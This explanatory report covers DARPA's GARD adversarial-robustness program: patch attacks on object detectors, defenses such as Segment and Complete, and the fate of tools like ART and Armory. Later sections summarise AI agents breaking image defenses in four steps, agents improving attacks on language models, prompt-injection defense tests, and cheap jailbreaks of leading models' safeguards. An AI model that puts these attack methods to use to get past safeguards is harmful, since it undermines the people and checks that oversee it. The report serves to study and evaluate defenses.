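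APRICOT and DAPRICOT differ mainly in what the attacker knew. MITRE had made only a third of the APRICOT patches for the detector that Armory used, and had fixed all of them in advance. For DAPRICOT, the attacker designed the patches against the detector under test and never had to print them. JPEG compression lowered the APRICOT score slightly, to 0.046, and left both DAPRICOT figures unchanged. A defense that does well on APRICOT may therefore fail against an attacker who can still adjust the patch.

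### Removing the patch

Segment and Complete, a GARD-funded defense by Liu and colleagues, finds adversarial patches and blacks them out before the image reaches the object detector. A separate network first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Because an attacker may design a patch to fool this network too, the researchers also trained it on patches made to do so.

A second step fills in what the network missed. If the patch is a square of known size, the program checks every position the square could occupy and blacks out each square that differs from the marked area by no more than a set fraction of the patch's area. If the patch is 100×100 pixels and the fraction is 10%, the blacked-out area is certain to cover the whole patch as long as the network gets no more than 1,000 pixels wrong. If the size is unknown, the program tries several sizes. This guarantee is weaker than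 a certificate because nothing limits how many errors an attacker can cause in the first step.

On COCO, the defended detector had an mAP of 0.440 against a 100×100 patch designed with full knowledge of the defense, compared with 0.144 for the undefended detector and 0.186 for adversarial training. On the original photographs, mAP stayed at 0.490, so the defense did not reduce accuracy. Most of the gain came from training on patches aimed at the marking network. With neither that training nor the filling-in step, mAP was 0.187.

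In DARPA's terms, DFOM was 0.86, and DIBD was about 7 with adversarial training as the baseline. Those scores would meet both second-phase targets for images but miss the third-phase DFOM target of 0.95. DIBD again depended heavily on the attack. With compression as the baseline, it was 1.3 when the attack ignored the defenses and 8.2 when the attack adapted to each one.

The inventors ran these tests themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that kind of evidence unreliable. But the tests were fairly broad, and the defense also worked against attack methods and patch shapes absent from the network's training, though each picture contained only one patch.

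The evidence from printed patches is much weaker. On APRICOT, the defense reduced the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successful attacks to 3 across 138 test photographs. The researchers had used the other photographs, most of the dataset, to train the marking network. The patches were made to attack other detectors and could not be adjusted to counter the defense.

### From pasted patches to rendered ones

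GARD's later scenarios moved to CARLA, an open driving simulator that let testers control the scene and lighting. These scenarios covered street views, overhead views and pedestrian tracking in video. In the first tracking test, an adversarial patch reduced the average overlap between the tracker's box and the real pedestrian from 0.59 to 0.18, and compressing the video as a defense did not help.

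Adding a second sensor worked better here than in the radar-and-optical scenario. With medium-sized patches, the mAP of a detector using only color images fell from 0.48 to 0.24, while that of a detector also using depth data fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. Each test used just ten images, and the attacker could change only the colors. By October 2022, according to a later version of Armory's *Scenarios*, the attacker could also change the depth data.

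The simulated scenes were still unrealistic in one respect. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, point out that GARD's seventh evaluation pasted patches into finished images, but lighting, perspective and the camera affect how a real patch looks. The researchers, most of them at Intel, rebuilt the evaluation's 20 scenes so that the simulator could render the patches itself. They measured an undefended detector's average precision, in percent.

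The detector scored 43.29% with a harmless picture in place of the patch. An attacker who ignored the effects of rendering reduced the score only to 38.73%, even with no limit on changes to the patch. An attacker who accounted for rendering reduced it to 4.22% with changes too faint to notice (at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps), and to zero with no limit. Pasting a patch onto an image can therefore make an attack look stronger than it would be in a real scene, but it can also understate the threat because it leaves out attacks designed to survive rendering.

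Faint patches are a particular problem for defenses that look for conspicuous patterns. Liu and colleagues had found that Segment and Complete still helped as patches became fainter, but less. Xu and colleagues did not test any defenses. Their patch results come from a simulator, and their separate test on paper used only six photographs.

In its call for proposals, DARPA promised at least one physical-world test in each phase. Of the scenarios in Armory's documentation, only APRICOT uses physically printed patches. The documentation describes the attacks in DAPRICOT and the driving scenes as "physical-like".

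### The missing scores

DARPA does not appear to have published a report that scores the GARD teams against the 2019 targets. The call required the testbed team to deliver its test results, so the agency presumably has them. GARD had at least seven rounds of evaluation, but the public record consists mainly of Armory's baseline results and teams' tests of their own defenses. Outsiders can calculate a DFOM for Segment and Complete from its published figures, but they can't tell whether GARD's official evaluators got a similar result or how many teams met their targets.

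## What became of the tools and ideas

### The handover to the Pentagon

DARPA works early in the research process and relies on other organizations to put its results to use. On March 27, 2024, Matt Turek told an audience at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that some of GARD's tools and capabilities had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI across the department. According to the transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), CDAO could adapt the tools to military needs, and everyone else could use the open-source versions. Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, some with researchers at Google, but when he described the handover he did not say which ones CDAO had received.

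*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, a set of February 2024 slides from the Pentagon's CDAO, already listed ART and Armory among the available tools for testing AI. CDAO's program for such tools is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, separate military programs built their own testing software before JATIC, with little assurance that one program's tools would work with another's.

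IBM worked with JATIC to build the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), a version of the toolbox for defense uses such as drones and surveillance. HEART contains a selection of ART's methods. Its documentation sorts them by whether an attack could work in the physical world, what kind of change it makes and how much the attacker knows. HEART also adds several things that ART lacks:

- It follows MAITE, a set of common software interfaces, so a tester can combine it with other JATIC tools.
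- It attaches metadata to assessments as a check on their quality.
- It has a graphical application for people who write little code, along with guides and worked examples.

Version 0.4.0 added a black-box patch attack and support for mean average precision (mAP), according to Safety CLI's *heart-library*. These additions help testers find a model's weaknesses but do not make the model more robust. The publicly documented parts of the handover are mostly testing tools like this one, and Turek named no fielded system that uses a GARD defense.

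CDAO no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense and now comes under the chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had helped the office move faster. CDAO's website still listed JATIC as a resource in mid-2026.

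### The state of the tools in 2026

ART is the only one of GARD's software tools with a large following. The table gives the latest figures for each tool. The monthly downloads for the two versions of Armory date from the second half of 2025 and come from the *armory-testbed* and *armory-library* pages of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The figure for ART dates from June 2026 and comes from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page.

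| Tool | Lead developer | Latest release | Last recorded code change | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armory | Two Six Technologies (development ended) | 0.19.2 | January 2024 | 227 |
| armory-library | Two Six Technologies | 24.6.1 | July 2025 | 61 |
| ART | IBM | 1.20.1 | December 2025 | 27,716 |

Two Six Technologies stopped developing the original Armory as GARD wound down. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, Armory's last substantial release, in October 2023, supported an eighth round of GARD evaluations, and the final release fixed one bug in the poisoning tests. According to a notice on the project, it is now only for GARD's research teams, and everyone else is directed to armory-library.

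JATIC helped fund this successor, armory-library. The original ran complete, fixed scenarios inside containers, whereas armory-library supplies parts from which engineers build their own tests, so it is easier to fit into other software. However, it concentrates on altered inputs, and its developers have described support for poisoning attacks only as a plan for future releases. Anyone who wants to repeat GARD's poisoning tests therefore needs the old code, which nobody maintains.

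Few people seem to have switched to *armory-library*, which had three downloads a week in May 2026, according to depscope. Its version numbers follow the calendar (23.10.4 came out in October 2023), so the latest release, 24.6.1, probably dates from June 2024.

IBM has given ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, but an IBM team still leads the work, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. ART had 1.9 million downloads by June 2026, though that total overstates the number of users because it includes downloads by automated software tests. About 63% of recent downloads were of the newest version, which suggests that many users keep up with new releases.

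ART's development has slowed. The latest release came out in July 2025, and OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* shows no code changes to ART between December 2025 and June 2026. Averlon's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a critical security flaw in all versions up to the July 2025 release. In one component, a malicious model file can run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it. This is a problem for a security tool because testers often have reason to load models they do not yet trust.

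APRICOT needs less upkeep because it is a finished set of photographs, and DARPA still lists it among GARD's resources. But its value as a test is limited because MITRE designed its patches to fool the object detectors of 2019.

### From a course for people to a test for AI

Google contributed a self-study course in testing defenses to the public resources, which Nicholas Carlini and Alex Kurakin published in 2020. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* calls the course's exercises "test dummies". In each one, the learner has to break a flawed defense from the research literature, rewritten to be as simple as possible. The course teaches people to fit an attack to a particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues had found that even the inventors of defenses often did this badly.

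Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) later used 24 of the exercises in *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can break defenses without human help. For comparison, they also wanted defenses as researchers had published them. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 with suitable defenses and public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce only 46, mostly because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Some papers had more than one defense or version of the code, so the final set contained 51 real-world defenses.

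An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. For color photographs, the limit is 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The agent has to return altered versions of all the images. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half of what it was before the attack. Carlini and colleagues had their agents work in four steps:

1. Get the defended model to run and label images.
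2. Rewrite it, if necessary, so that a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel affects the output.
3. Change the images once in the direction that should increase the model's error, to check that the direction is useful.
4. Repeat this in many smaller steps and return the altered images.

The results below come from that paper and from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025. All the named models are Anthropic's.

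| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Performance on the exercises poorly predicted performance against real-world defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many real-world defenses.

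The failures are weak evidence of the defenses' strength. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real-world defenses. In 20 of its 40 failures, it never got past the first step, so it never began to attack. No model in the first round of tests broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Messy or outdated code protected these defenses, and a more capable programmer could get past it. The attacks cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defense.

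These are the newest scores, but they come from models well over a year old. Agents have since become much better programmers and have begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an AI coding agent repeatedly improve existing attacks on language models. The resulting attacks did considerably better than all existing methods in their tests. Agents can now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do, which should make it easier both to test a defense properly and to break one in use.

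### Defending before the attacks come

DARPA's next program in this field, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems. The two-year program aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Plans include one exercise with a self-driving ground vehicle and another with an autonomous drone, both in the conditions where the military would use them.

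SABER also differs from GARD in measuring effects on the mission, such as how fast the vehicle travels or how often the drone completes its task, whereas GARD's metrics were based on a model's accuracy. SABER counts the time and cost of preparing the attack as well. The difference matters because a detector can miss an object in a few video frames without affecting the vehicle, but one mistake at the wrong moment can stop it.

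In March 2025, six years after DARPA announced GARD, SABER program manager Nathaniel Bastian told potential bidders at the program's opening briefing that adversarial attacks had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". His slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), also say that nobody was red-teaming AI systems in operational conditions and that troops were using such systems without knowing the risks. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore weak evidence that the systems are safe or that the threat GARD prepared for exists mainly in laboratories.

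Draper justified GARD by arguing that defenders should not wait for such evidence. In the Open Source Initiative interview, he compared AI with the early internet, when people connected the world's computers before thinking about malicious users, leaving security experts to catch up. He expected AI to spread from uses where mistakes are harmless, such as film recommendations, to cars and trains. An attacker who could make self-driving cars crash could paralyze a city without touching a military target. Draper also said that businesses had already been attacked, and recalled that malware makers had fooled a company's AI-based detector as early as 2017. This does not contradict Bastian if "operational settings" means military ones.

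Draper said that each new defense prompts a new attack, and that a defense "that will be perfect forever" was probably impossible. He therefore wanted developers everywhere to build on ART, so that they could all quickly adopt a better defense when someone invented one.

That plan depends on new defenses being added regularly to the toolbox, and ART's recent releases show little sign of that. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version added support for newer object detectors and a new way to score robustness, but no defenses. It also dropped support for two older machine learning libraries, along with the attacks that worked only with them.

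### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers remain vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later researchers showed to be ineffective. The defended classifiers in their benchmark averaged about 86% accuracy with no attack and 63.5% under attacks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy under a skilled attack is probably much lower, since Claude often could not get the code to run. Certified defenses have a proven minimum accuracy under attack, but only for small changes or a single patch of limited size.

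Much of the recent work concerns language models, which GARD's 2019 plan did not cover. Attackers use two main methods. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against both. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 2020 study of image defenses, which reached the same conclusion.

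*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection with fixed attacks and then with attacks adapted to each defense. It also measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The table shows results for three defenses on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defense | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed | Tasks completed with no attack |
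|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| ProtectAI | 8.2% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 3.6% | 7.7% | 18.3% |

Without a defense, the agent completed 46.7% of its tasks. Adapting the attack roughly doubled the attack's success rate against all three defenses, but the bigger problem was often that the defenses made the agent less useful. An agent protected by ProtectAI resisted most attacks but did almost no work. Neither DFOM nor DIBD would have detected this loss.

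Two other defenses in the test, Progent and ROPE, held up fairly well against the adapted attacks, but with Progent the agent could complete fewer than 7% of its tasks. Of the defenses that worked against fixed attacks, only ROPE avoided a large loss of usefulness.

Some newer results look better. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks and that the agents remained useful. However, the defense's developers ran these tests themselves. They also tried AutoDojo's method with another model, but left the results out of their adaptive tests because the method barely improved on the original attacks. They acknowledged that a proper test in that setting would need stronger attacks. The defense may be strong, or nobody may have found the right attack yet.

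Defenses also vary widely between companies. In 2026 the research organization FAR.AI attacked four leading models' safeguards against dangerous misuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. In Grok's weakest area, the cost was $24. Every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defense already existed. To fix them, the weaker models' developers needed only the kind of sharing between companies that Draper had hoped ART would bring about.
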